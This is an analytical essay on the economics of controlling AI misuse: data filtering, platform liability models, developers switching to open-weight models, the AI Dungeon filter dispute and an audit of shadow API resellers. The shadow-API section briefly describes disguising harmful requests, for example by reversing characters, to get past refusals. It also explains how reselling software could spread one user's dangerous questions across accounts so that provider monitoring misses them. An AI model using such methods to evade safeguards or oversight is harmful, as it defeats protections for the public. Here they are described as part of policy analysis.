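Bengio and colleagues also note that filtering seems more effective against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. They add that a developer can't be sure of catching every harmful document in an enormous dataset. Hacking is particularly hard to filter out because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and Z.ai could hardly remove that knowledge and still sell a good coding model. Filtering is therefore least promising for hacking, the capability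 that has spread fastest.

Filtering also depends on each developer choosing to do it. It does not affect unfiltered models that people have already downloaded, and one capable model from a company that does not filter is enough to make the knowledge available.

### Using the delay

The other response accepts that capabilities will spread and tries to make them less harmful by the time they do. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide this work into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For the fraudulent email to Dana, police could break up the fraud ring, her email company could block the link, and her bank could refund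 the money.

The value of a delay depends on how quickly this work goes. Suppose that the monthly damage attackers could do with a new capability halves every *h* months as defenders make repairs. A delay of *L* months then prevents a share of the total damage equal to 1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*). With a delay of six and a half months, the results are:

| Time for defenders to halve the possible damage | Share of total damage the delay prevents |
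|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% |
| 6.5 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 31% |
| 24 months | 17% |

The same control is worth more than four times as much in the top row as in the bottom one, even though the provider does the same thing in both. Real repairs don't follow such a smooth curve, but the comparison explains why people who agree about the lag can still disagree about whether hosted controls are worth keeping.

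Anthropic tried to use the delay this way with Mythos Preview, giving the model only to trusted defenders at first through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models were widely available. Saxe objects that this kept the model from most defenders, who then had to face attackers equipped with GLM-5.2. Both points can be true, because the chosen defenders could fix software that everybody uses, but a hospital outside the programme couldn't use the model to check its own systems.

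Open-weight models can help the defenders who were left out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

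Repairing internet cryptography will test how fast defenders can move. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves up to seven months to fix their own systems. That is about as long as the lag Epoch AI estimates for hacking, and most organisations have fewer engineers than these two companies.

Even a prompt security fix can put users at risk if it is published before they receive it, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers will need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and a hospital that waits weeks to install updates will be exposed for longer still.

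## Whether a platform polices developers who can leave

Nobody can restore a control that an attacker has stripped out of a downloaded model. A company that still supplies something a developer needs can enforce rules, but it has to decide whether enforcement is worth the customers it may lose. The four views differ largely in what they assume about that decision. People who expect hosted providers to keep their controls assume that providers lose little by policing developers, while people who look to app stores and payment firms assume that developers can't manage without those services. Economists' models of similar decisions in other markets separate a company's power to enforce a rule from its incentive to do so.

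### Platforms as private regulators

*Platform Rules* (Boudreau and Hagiu, 2009) compares multi-sided platforms to regulators. A platform's owner decides who may join and how members may deal with one another, and enforces those decisions through contracts, technology and information as well as prices. The owner has a commercial reason to do this, because one member's bad conduct can drive away the people other members want to reach.

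Atari, the leading maker of home video game consoles in the early 1980s, had this reason to police developers but no technical way to stop other companies from making cartridges for its console without permission. Poor games flooded the shops. Buyers couldn't easily tell a good game from a bad one before paying, many stopped buying, and the American market crashed in 1983. The crash hurt the makers of good games too. Some of Atari's own games were also poor, so outside developers weren't solely to blame. Nintendo, which helped revive the market a few years later, put a chip in its console that blocked any cartridge without a matching chip, so developers needed Nintendo's approval.

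A hosted model provider is in nearly the opposite position. It can cancel a developer's access at once, but the people a harmful developer hurts are often not the provider's customers. If a fraudster uses a model to write to Dana, who ordered a wheel from the bicycle parts shop, the provider loses no business from Dana because she was never its customer. The fraudster can also switch to another model, whereas a developer whom Nintendo turned away had no other way to sell games to people who owned only a Nintendo.

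### The competitive bottleneck

Mobile phones show where this kind of power comes from. Most people use one network, so anyone who wants to call Dana has to go through hers. That lets her network charge other phone companies a high price for connecting their calls, even if networks compete fiercely to sign her up.

Economists call a market a competitive bottleneck when one group single-homes (uses only one platform) and the other wants to join every platform. The platforms compete for the single-homing group, and each then has a monopoly over access to the members it has won. *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Armstrong, 2005) models this case alongside two simpler markets, one with a single platform and one in which everybody chooses just one of several.

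Developers don't escape a platform's power merely by multi-homing, because that power depends mainly on how many platforms its users use. If a developer sells the same app through five assistants, and each user has only one of them, a ban by one assistant cuts the developer off from users it can't reach through the other four. The ban matters much less if those users also have accounts with the other assistants.

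Armstrong's model is about prices, but it can be extended to rules. A platform that can charge developers a lot for access can instead require them to pass a security review. Refusing access is like setting a price that no developer could pay.

A platform with power over developers doesn't necessarily use it harshly. Belleflamme and Peitz (2018), in *Platform Competition*, compared a market in which both buyers and sellers use one platform with a market in which sellers can use two. They found that sellers can pay less and buyers more in the second market, contrary to what many economists had assumed, and that buyers, sellers and platforms can all be better off when sellers use both platforms. Makers of personal computer operating systems, for example, have power over software developers because most people use a single system, yet they have generally let developers build for their systems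 free or cheaply and earned their money from users.

A new app directory with no apps is hard to sell, just like an operating system with no programs. Its owner may accept doubtful apps while building up a selection, even if developers have no other way to reach the directory's users. The owner could make its bans more effective by forbidding developers to work with competitors, but in Belleflamme and Peitz's model, buyers are worse off whenever platforms profit from such exclusivity.

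A more awkward problem with relying on bottlenecks for safety is that buyer lock-in makes a platform's rules effective but also weakens one of its motives for enforcing them. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) notes that a platform may police sellers because it fears that buyers will otherwise leave. If buyers are locked in, sellers can't reach them elsewhere, so the platform can impose almost any rule it likes. But it has less reason to protect buyers who can't credibly threaten to leave. Few people will change phones because a store sells an app they find disgusting, which may partly explain why Apple and Google could remove a nudification app within days of a complaint but did so little to find such apps themselves.

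### Whether a model API has two sides

The bottleneck argument applies only if a company has users whom developers want to reach. Hagiu and Wright (2011), in *Multi-Sided Platforms*, offer a strict test, defining a multi-sided platform as an organisation that creates value mainly by enabling two or more types of affiliated customers to interact directly. An interaction is direct if the customers, not the company in the middle, control its main terms, such as the price. Customers are affiliated if they knowingly joined the platform and had to join to reach the other side.

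A supermarket fails this test because shoppers buy from the supermarket, not from the manufacturers. E-Ink, whose display technology is used in e-readers such as Amazon's Kindle, fails because neither publishers nor readers sign up with it, even though its screens help publishers reach readers. Only device makers deal with E-Ink, so Hagiu and Wright call it an input supplier.

Hagiu and Wright wrote long before AI assistants existed, so applying their test to AI takes some judgement. But a plain model API closely resembles E-Ink's screens. The bicycle shop's customers may read emails that a model wrote without having an account with its provider or knowing its name. If the shop changes models overnight, Dana won't notice. Printing the model's name at the bottom of each email wouldn't make the provider a platform, because Hagiu and Wright don't count brand awareness, such as Intel's or Dolby's,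 as affiliation. They also class Amazon's web services as an input supplier, although Amazon's shop is partly a platform.

An assistant with its own app directory is a platform, because people open accounts with it and developers submit apps to it in order to deal with each other. The test can apply to one part of an organisation, so OpenAI can be an input supplier when it sells API access and a platform when it runs a plugin directory. This fits how OpenAI treats developers. It abolished pre-launch review for applications built on its API but still reviews plugins before its users can install them.

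Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, is an intermediate case. In 2005 it began letting outside developers build business applications with its tools. Some applications added features to Salesforce's own program, so their developers needed its users, while others were unrelated to the program and could be sold to anyone. Hagiu and Wright conclude that the more these outside applications complemented Salesforce's own product, the closer Salesforce was to a platform. By the same reasoning, a model provider has more power over a developer whose product works only inside the provider's assistant than over one who uses the same model to sort invoices.

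| Company | Who signs up with it | What a rejected developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a plain model API | Developers | That model, until an equally good one appears |
| Router | Developers and model providers | One way of buying models that are also on sale elsewhere |
| Assistant with an app directory | Developers and users | Users who rely on that assistant alone |
| Phone app store | Developers and phone owners | Owners who can't install apps another way |
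| Free orchestration framework | Nobody | Nothing, since the developer can keep using a copy |

An input supplier can still have a lot of power while its product is scarce. Anthropic did when it made Amazon's cloud customers share their Claude Fable 5 traffic. But a platform's power comes from its users' habits, which may last much longer than a supplier's lead of a few months.

Switching platforms may also be harder for a developer than the one-line code change suggests. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) points out that a developer's code may run on several platforms while other things stay behind, including the memory that users have allowed an agent to keep, the reputation the platform has given it, and the records used to decide which tasks to send it. A developer with two years of good ratings on one platform would have to start again on another. This gives the platform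 some power over developers who could technically leave in an afternoon, but less over a newly registered fraudster, who has no ratings to lose.

A supplier that wants more lasting power can try to become a platform, but its customers may object. Brightcove, whose software plays videos on media companies' websites, once tried to set up its own video portal for viewers. Hagiu and Wright report that the portal failed because the media companies saw it as a competitor to their own sites. The bicycle shop would probably object too if its model provider made the shop's customers sign in with the provider before they could read a reply.

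### When blocking a harmful firm pays

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform's decision whether to police the firms that use it. The platform lets firms interact with users and charges each firm a price, *p*, per interaction. Some firms are harmful and the rest are safe. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction but are more likely to injure the user. Each firm knows its type, but the platform doesn't.

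The platform can look for harmful firms, which Hua and Spier call auditing. Its effort, *e*, is the probability that it detects a harmful firm and blocks it. The cost of that effort, *c*(*e*), rises more and more steeply, so perfect detection would be infinitely expensive. When a user suffers harm, a court may order the firm, the platform or both to pay. If *λ* is the share of harmful firms, *w* is what the platform pays for each injury, and *θ*ₕ and *θ*ₛ are the chances that an interaction with a harmful or a safe firm causes an injury, the platform's profit is:

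(1 − *e*)*λ*(*p* − *θ*ₕ*w*) + (1 − *λ*)(*p* − *θ*ₛ*w*) − *c*(*e*)

The first part is the profit from harmful firms that escape detection, the second is the profit from safe firms, and the last is the cost of auditing. Each time the platform blocks a harmful firm, it loses the price *p* and avoids an expected liability payment of *θ*ₕ*w*. It therefore has a reason to audit only if *θ*ₕ*w* is greater than *p*. If so, it increases its effort until the cost of a little more effort equals the gain from it.

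Suppose a harmful firm makes $30 from each interaction and a safe one makes $20. The harmful firm injures the user half the time and the safe firm one time in ten, and each injury costs the user $100. On average, the harmful firm does $50 of damage to make $30, while the safe firm does $10 of damage to make $20. If courts can't collect anything from either type, the platform charges $20, which is the most a safe firm will pay. Blocking a harmful firm loses the platform that $20 and saves it half of whatever it would pay per injury. The platform therefore won't audit unless it has to pay more than $40 for each injury.

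Raising the price wouldn't solve the problem, because at $21 the safe firms would leave and the harmful ones would stay. A higher price would screen out harmful firms only if firms had to pay enough for the injuries they cause. In this example the threshold is $25 per injury, at which both types would have an average of $17.50 before paying the platform. Above $25, harmful firms have less than safe ones, so the platform can drive them out by raising its price, though it may still prefer a lower price that keeps everybody.

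Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they have too little money to pay damages, and a fraudster who hides abroad under a false name is just as hard to collect from. Charging more for API access would therefore probably drive away hobbyists and small companies before it drove away a profitable scam. Hua and Spier's analysis implies that a provider has to find and block such fraudsters, and that it won't do so unless it faces liability.

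Hua and Spier also calculate the liability that would lead the platform to audit the right amount. In the example, it is $80 per injury, not the full $100. When the platform blocks a harmful firm, it counts only its lost $20 fee, whereas they count the firm's entire $30 gain as a loss to society. A platform that paid the full $100 would therefore audit too much by their standard. Counting the gain this way is reasonable for a firm that sells a slightly dangerous product, but rather odd for a thief. Someone who gives no weight to a thief's profits would make the platform pay the full $100.

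The result depends on who suffers the harm. Hua and Spier extend the model to shops such as Amazon's, where users can refuse to buy. If buyers see how carefully the platform audits and take all possible harm into account, they pay more on a safer platform, so the platform has enough reason to audit even without liability. This motive weakens if buyers can't see the auditing, and it disappears if all the harm falls on outsiders whom buyers ignore. A developer choosing an AI model can't easily see how many scammers the provider has banned, and the victims of those scams are outsiders.

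Mistakes also weaken a platform's incentive to police firms, because it loses the fees of each safe firm it blocks by accident. Hua and Spier find that courts may then need to impose more liability on the platform to get the same policing effort.

Competition has less predictable effects in their model, where each user chooses one of two platforms but firms can join both. Because safety attracts users, fierce competition for them can push the platforms to audit more than they should. It would therefore be wrong to assume that competition always lowers standards. But a plain API provider competes for the developers it would be policing, not for the people those developers might harm.

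### What exit does to the calculation

In Hua and Spier's model, a firm that the platform blocks has no other business to turn to, so the harm it would have done stops. Real firms often carry on elsewhere. Kaul's *Digital Platforms Now Write Rules* describes this happening with holiday rentals in Paris. French law limited short-term rentals of entire homes to 120 days a year unless the owner had a licence. Airbnb began monitoring compliance in the city's first four districts in January 2018. A year later it started blocking the calendars of unlicensed homes there once they reached the limit.

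Kaul studied more than a million listings and found that compliance rose in those districts, but some hosts got around the limit by also advertising on other sites, such as Vrbo. Kaul concludes that competition between platforms reduced compliance in this case. Airbnb enforced the limit despite losing bookings, perhaps because widespread lawbreaking would have threatened its reputation and legal position.

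An example with invented numbers can show how developers' ability to leave affects the decision that Hua and Spier describe. Suppose a hosted provider has 1,000 developers, of whom 50 are harmful. The provider earns $2,000 a year from each developer after the cost of serving them. Each harmful developer causes $100,000 of harm a year, and the provider bears 5% of that, or $5,000, through lawsuits and fines. The provider is considering a control that would catch all 50 and cost nothing to run.

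Blocking the 50 would save the provider $250,000 in liability but lose it $100,000 in revenue, a net gain of $150,000. But the control might also annoy harmless developers, perhaps by making everybody show a passport or by delaying answers while it checks them. Each harmless developer who leaves costs the provider $2,000, so the provider loses money by keeping the control if more than 75 of the 950 (7.9%) leave.

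Society's gain is much larger. The 50 harmful developers were causing $5 million of harm a year. With displacement of 60%, $3 million of that continues through other suppliers and the control prevents $2 million. If 76 harmless developers leave, the provider is $2,000 worse off and has a financial reason to drop a control that spares other people $2 million of harm. Switching suppliers would have to cost those 76 developers more than $26,000 each to outweigh that benefit.

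The provider's calculation doesn't include displacement. The provider saves $250,000 in liability whether the fraudsters give up or move to a competitor. At 100% displacement the control would prevent no harm, yet the provider would still gain $150,000 if no harmless developers left. Such incentives can therefore lead a company to drop a useful control or keep a useless one.

A provider that blocks *H* harmful developers breaks even if *H*(*L* − *r*) ÷ *r* harmless developers leave, where *L* is its liability for each harmful developer and *r* is its revenue from each developer. The table shows how the provider's annual gain or loss changes with its share of the harm and the number of harmless developers who leave.

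| Share of harm the provider bears | Nobody leaves | 50 leave | 100 leave | 200 leave | Departures it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$50,000 | −$150,000 | −$250,000 | −$450,000 | None: it loses anyway |
| 2% | $0 | −$100,000 | −$200,000 | −$400,000 | 0 |
| 5% | $150,000 | $50,000 | −$50,000 | −$250,000 | 75 |
| 10% | $400,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 | 200 |
| 20% | $900,000 | $800,000 | $700,000 | $500,000 | 450 |

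With a 1% share of the liability, the provider would rather keep the harmful developers, even if no harmless developer objected to the control. Doubling its share from 5% to 10% more than doubles the number of harmless developers it can lose before the control stops being worthwhile, because the revenue it loses from the 50 harmful developers stays the same. At 40%, it could lose every harmless developer and still break even, so it might be better off closing the API than leaving it unpoliced. Heavy liability can therefore push a company out of a market as well as make it more careful.

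The result also depends on how common harmful developers are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were harmful, a provider bearing 5% of the harm would gain $30,000 by blocking them, and would lose money overall if blocking caused more than 15 departures. Providers therefore have less incentive to control rare misuse than common misuse, unless each rare case does correspondingly more harm.

Customers also differ greatly in size. A single bank that brings the provider $200,000 a year could cancel the original $150,000 gain by leaving. This helps explain why providers offer some large customers exemptions from data retention but apply the standard terms to a bicycle shop.

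Under this calculation, providers are most likely to choose controls that honest developers never notice. A classifier that works in the background may drive nobody away, even if it catches fewer fraudsters than an identity check would. Suppose the classifier catches 30 of the 50 harmful developers, while the identity check catches all 50 but drives away 100 harmless ones. If the provider bears 5% of the harm, it gains $90,000 from the classifier and loses $50,000 from the identity check. It would choose the classifier, although with the same 60% displacement the classifier would prevent $800,000 less harm than the identity check.

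A provider can narrow this gap by checking only some customers, as OpenAI does when it requires identity checks for certain models and features. Harmless developers who don't use those features then have no reason to leave. Governments could also impose the same liability on every hosted provider, which would make switching providers less attractive to both honest and dishonest developers. That liability would not affect someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. Its effects on safety spending along the supply chain are harder to work out.

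### What the example leaves out

The largest omission in Hua and Spier's basic model is reputation. The model predicts that a platform with no liability won't audit firms that can't pay for the harm they do, but companies with little legal liability do police their customers. Lefouili and Madio give several reasons. A shop that wants repeat customers has more reason to remove dangerous goods than one that sells to each customer only once. A video site may remove violent material because advertisers don't want their brands next to it, and a company may act early in the hope of avoiding stricter laws.

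A model provider may similarly lose sales, employees or the goodwill of politicians if a newspaper reports that its model helped a fraud ring. In the example, these losses work like extra liability, so a provider that bears 1% of the harm in court and expects bad publicity to cost it another 4% of the harm will behave like one with 5% liability. But bad publicity has this effect only for harm that people notice and can trace to the provider, and a victim of a well-written scam email rarely learns which model wrote it.

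Some developers may also prefer a provider for its strong controls, although buyers mostly want protection for themselves. If the identity check drives away 100 harmless developers but attracts 40 new ones who want a careful supplier, the provider loses a net 60 customers and still makes $30,000. The cost of enforcement therefore depends on the net change in harmless customers, and counting only those who leave would overstate it.

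The example also assumes that the control costs nothing and makes no mistakes. If monitoring cost $100 a year for each of the original 1,000 developers, the gain would fall from $150,000 to $50,000, and the provider would break even at 25 departures. If the control were free but wrongly blocked 19 harmless developers, 56 others could leave before the provider began to lose money.

Very large harms are another difficulty, because a provider can't pay more than it has. If it owns $10 billion, it may treat a $100 billion disaster as no worse for itself than a $10 billion one. Hua and Spier worry about firms that can't pay damages, but they assume that the platform can. That assumption is sensible for most fraud, but less so for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

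## Whether developers leave, and whether controls are the reason

A hosted provider loses customers because of a safety control only if those customers would otherwise have stayed. A developer who leaves for a cheaper model would have left without the control too. Usage data now give a good idea of how easily developers switch, but a much poorer idea of why. The clearest case of a control driving customers away involves a text game from 2021.

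### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is an adventure game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a Utah startup, launched it in December 2019 with a model that OpenAI had published, then added GPT-3 through OpenAI's API in July 2020. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

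In spring 2021, OpenAI's new monitoring system found that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were getting it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. In *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says instead that it learned of such stories itself and approached OpenAI. Both companies agreed that the stories had to stop, but Latitude had very little time to decide how. It could build its own filters or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models, and Latitude recalls that the "risk of getting shut down was real".

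Latitude built its own filter in a hurry. Some players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. An automatic system wrongly banned some people, and some players lost their accounts over text the model had written. Staff also read players' private stories, which Latitude says it had to do to comply with OpenAI's policy. Players later found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, and Latitude says it then discovered that OpenAI's original model contained some too.

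Players protested, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Adult fiction was popular in the game, so a broad filter on sexual content would have affected many of them. One player had found a security flaw that exposed every story, and analysed 188,000 of them. About 31% contained words that suggested explicit sexual content, Wired reported.

In August 2021, Latitude and OpenAI agreed that if a player's request triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send it to one of its own models instead of blocking it. Latitude said in an announcement, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, that players could then continue without filters that went beyond Latitude's own policies. The replies would be slower. Latitude also stopped having staff read private stories that month.

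OpenAI's filter still controlled what OpenAI's model would write. But with OpenAI's consent, Latitude's rules now applied to any request the filter caught, so the filter no longer determined what players could read. In this case, the control passed to the application builder, as the second of the four views predicts, and became looser.

Some players had already gone elsewhere. NovelAI, a paid rival that opened to the public in June 2021, used open models from EleutherAI and encrypted its users' stories. KoboldAI, a free program, let people run a model on their own computers. Latitude later changed its main provider and redesigned the game so it no longer depended on a single one. It had a good reason to do this, because having no other supplier had let OpenAI demand changes quickly.

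The controls clearly drove people away, but it is harder to say which part of them did. Players objected to the limits on content, the number of false alarms, and strangers reading their stories. AI Dungeon says that even players who understood OpenAI's policy had trouble writing stories because of the false alarms. A more accurate filter with no human readers might have kept many players. Angry posts on social media are a poor guide to how many people left.

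### Open-weight models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's records cover far more people than one game does, but they contain no direct evidence of motives. For *State of AI*, researchers from the company and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied billions of requests made over about two years. They could see which model handled each request, when, and how many tokens it used, but not the text. To estimate what people used models for, OpenRouter ran a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt.

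Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Their use jumped when strong new models came out and stayed higher afterwards, which suggests people were doing more than trying them out. Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight use, and programming another 15% to 20%.

The researchers suggest that open models appeal to roleplayers partly because content filters often restrict them less. This explanation fits the trend over 2025, when closed models' share of roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May to 42% late in the year. The drop is the best sign in OpenRouter's data that hosted providers lose some customers because of filters.

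It is still fairly weak evidence. Roleplayers may also want a model they can adapt to a particular character, or a cheap one for long conversations. Many were evidently content with closed models, which still handled 42% of the tokens. The category is also very broad, covering games and interactive stories. In one version of the study it includes everything the classifier labelled as adult, while the web version of *State of AI* lists adult material separately.

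Roleplay on open models made up only about 17% of OpenRouter's traffic (52% of a third), so roleplayers who came to escape a filter accounted for at most that share. Most of the roleplay was probably harmless, as it was in AI Dungeon.

### The surge in 2026

Open-weight models then grew much faster. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) puts their share of tokens at 31% in the week of December 1, 2025, and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. When converted to token counts, these shares do not look like a mass departure from closed models.

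| | Week of December 1, 2025 | Week of November 23, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.4 trillion tokens | 250 trillion | 46-fold |
| Open-weight models | 1.7 trillion | 195 trillion | 116-fold |
| Closed models | 3.7 trillion | 55 trillion | 15-fold |

Use of closed models grew about 15-fold while their share fell from 69% to 22%. Some customers surely left them, but most of the drop in share came from new work going to open models. Fradkin noticed in early 2025 that some new models mainly attracted new users, while others took business from competitors.

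Much of the new work comes from agents. They sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, up from 19% the previous December. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October was 86,200 tokens long, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request.

Price matters a great deal at that length. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter but only about a quarter of the tokens, so their average token cost roughly nine times as much as an open model's. Price explained little about which models people chose in the 2025 study, but it probably explains much more now. In early January, agent use cost more per token than human use, but by November it cost less than a third as much.

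Open-weight models improved at the same time. OpenRouter says only a few labs had models good enough for long autonomous tasks in January and February, but open-weight models became capable of them as the year went on. A developer who had wanted a cheaper agent could then get one, even if it was some months behind the best.

OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical buyers of AI, since a bank, for example, may buy from one provider under a long contract. And a single popular model can move the totals. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was at 77.8 trillion tokens a week, nearly eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5, the most-used closed model. Usage of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell by 65% in a week, while usage of Claude Opus 5.5 rose by 46%. Safety rules seldom change that fast, so they are unlikely to explain such swings.

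Vercel's AI Gateway, another router, recorded a similar trend but a lower share. Open-weight models processed 56% of its tokens in August, while the average price per token fell by 23.2% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". These measurements leave out most of the models people run on their own machines, which is where a developer who wanted to avoid every outside control would probably run them.

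Switching has become very easy. On November 16, Hugging Face began sending requests for language models through OpenRouter. A developer can now use one API to call any open-weight model on Hugging Face that a provider serves, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026). More than 80 providers take part, and OpenRouter picks one for each request.

A better way to test motives would be to study a provider that tightened one control without changing its prices or models. If customers whose work the control affected then left faster than others, the control was probably the reason. Hosted providers could make this comparison from their own records. The AI Dungeon case comes close to such a test, but it lacks a count of the people who left.

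Until somebody publishes that comparison, price and quality are the more likely explanation for most of the surge. If so, a provider that removed its filters would win back few lost customers, and it has less to gain from weakening controls than its falling share suggests. Price competition can still weaken controls, because a provider matching a rival's price has less money to spend on monitoring.

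### Shadow APIs

Some developers route around a provider because it won't sell to them. OpenAI doesn't offer direct access to its API in China, Russia or Iran, for example, and Anthropic prohibits sales in regions it doesn't support. Others can't afford the official price or don't have a payment method the provider accepts. Many of these developers turn to shadow APIs.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited this market. The audit covered only undisclosed resellers that offered leading closed models and got around regional limits, so it excluded OpenRouter and cloud companies such as Microsoft.

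The audit began with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects whose code called a language model's API. Twenty-one of these used at least one shadow API. Searching other code for the same web addresses eventually turned up 17 services used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services have since closed. The audit relied on published code, and fraudsters don't publish theirs, so it gives no estimate of how many criminals use these services.

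Zhang and colleagues then tested three popular services in depth. They bought access to eight models from each and counted each model sold by a service as one endpoint, for 24 in total. They used fingerprinting, which means sending each endpoint carefully chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers looked more like another model's. Three more matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version.

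Some of the apparent substitutes were much cheaper. Two services sold GPT-5 but returned answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Other mismatches were less suspicious. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5. A fingerprint can't prove which model produced an answer, but when the researchers tested the method on six endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones only 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm.

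The shadow versions gave less harmful answers than the official models in some cases and more harmful answers in others. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests, disguised in four ways to get past refusals, and had another model score the answers, with higher scores for more harmful ones. When the disguise reversed the characters in the request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on one test, while the three shadow versions scored about 0.67. With another disguise, one shadow service's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official version scored 0.02, though both scores are very low.

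A service may score lower because its model gives worse answers to all requests, including harmful ones, rather than because it has better safety controls. The shadow versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash also answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. The fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three cases, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

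The audit also helps explain what the original provider can no longer see. Suppose 500 people buy Claude from one shadow API, and one of them spends a month asking about a dangerous virus. If the service passes the questions to Anthropic, Anthropic's filters can still check each one, but the company can't tell which of the 500 people sent it, or from where. Eleven of the 17 services use open-source reselling software that manages keys and directs requests. An operator could use it to spread one person's questions over several accounts, so Anthropic might never see the whole month's questions together.

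If the service secretly uses a cheaper model, Anthropic receives nothing, so its filters don't check the questions and its investigators have no record of them. The buyer still believes that Claude wrote the answers. Safety researchers who test "Claude" through such a service can make the same mistake and may publish results about a different model.

People who buy through resellers often do so because of a control, but that control is the provider's rule about who may buy access. The rule excludes honest students in unsupported countries as well as fraudsters, and demand from both groups supports resellers that either can use.

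### What holds developers in place

Large companies switch providers less than the router data suggest. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites market reports in which Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. But companies were spending more and adding providers, and rarely replaced one with another, so OpenAI could lose share without losing many customers. Anthropic's growth suggests that its safety rules didn't put off most corporate buyers, though it might have grown faster with looser ones.

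Some developers keep using the same model even on a router, where switching takes one line of code. *State of AI* found that some of a model's early users kept using it much longer than later users did. The researchers think these early users had found the first model that suited their task.

Developers stay partly because of their experience with a model. A bank might spend a year learning which instructions a model misinterprets and building tests around its behavior, and it would have to repeat some of that work if it switched. The bicycle parts shop, which only needs polite replies about brake levers, would have much less to relearn.

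In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse how a provider might respond to this kind of lock-in. Their economic model has two periods. In the first, an incumbent provider sells a deployer access to its AI model, which the deployer adapts into a product. In the second, a rival offers another AI model, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

The incumbent sets a high or a low fee and decides how open to be. Openness means the information, tools and rights it gives people for adapting its model, from good documentation to downloadable weights. More openness makes the deployer's work easier, so the deployer uses the model more. But some of what the incumbent publishes, such as tools for preparing data, also makes it easier to adopt the rival's model later. Experience with the incumbent's model discourages switching, because what the deployer learns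 doesn't help with the rival's.

Let *Q* be how much the deployer uses the model in the first period, *k* the strength of the learning effect, and *η* the incumbent's openness. If both providers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays when:

*kQ* ≥ *η*

The left side is the benefit of experience, and the right side is the help that the incumbent's openness gives its rival. The incumbent has three strategies worth considering:

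- **Harvest.** It charges the high fee, opens up fully and lets the deployer leave in the second period.
- **Defend.** It charges the high fee but limits its openness just enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate.** It charges the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model more and gains more experience. It can then be more open than under Defend and still keep the deployer.

The most profitable strategy depends on *k*. The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to one of their own sets of numbers, with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and full openness of 1.5.

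| Learning effect, *k* | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 7.8 | **8.1** | 7.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | **9.0** | 1.29 |

In the middle row, the deployer would use the model more at first under full openness (*Q* = 3.1), but the benefit of experience would be only 0.66, well below 1.5, so the deployer would leave. With openness of 0.36, first-period use falls to 1.7. The incumbent earns less in the first period but keeps the deployer, and its second-period earnings more than make up the loss.

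A provider may therefore withhold its weights and tools simply to stop customers from switching. An outsider can't easily distinguish this from caution about misuse, because the provider acts the same way in both cases. The commercial motive can help safety by accident, since a deployer who stays with the provider also stays under its filters. But safety can't depend on that motive, because the provider may release its weights and tools if Harvest becomes more profitable.

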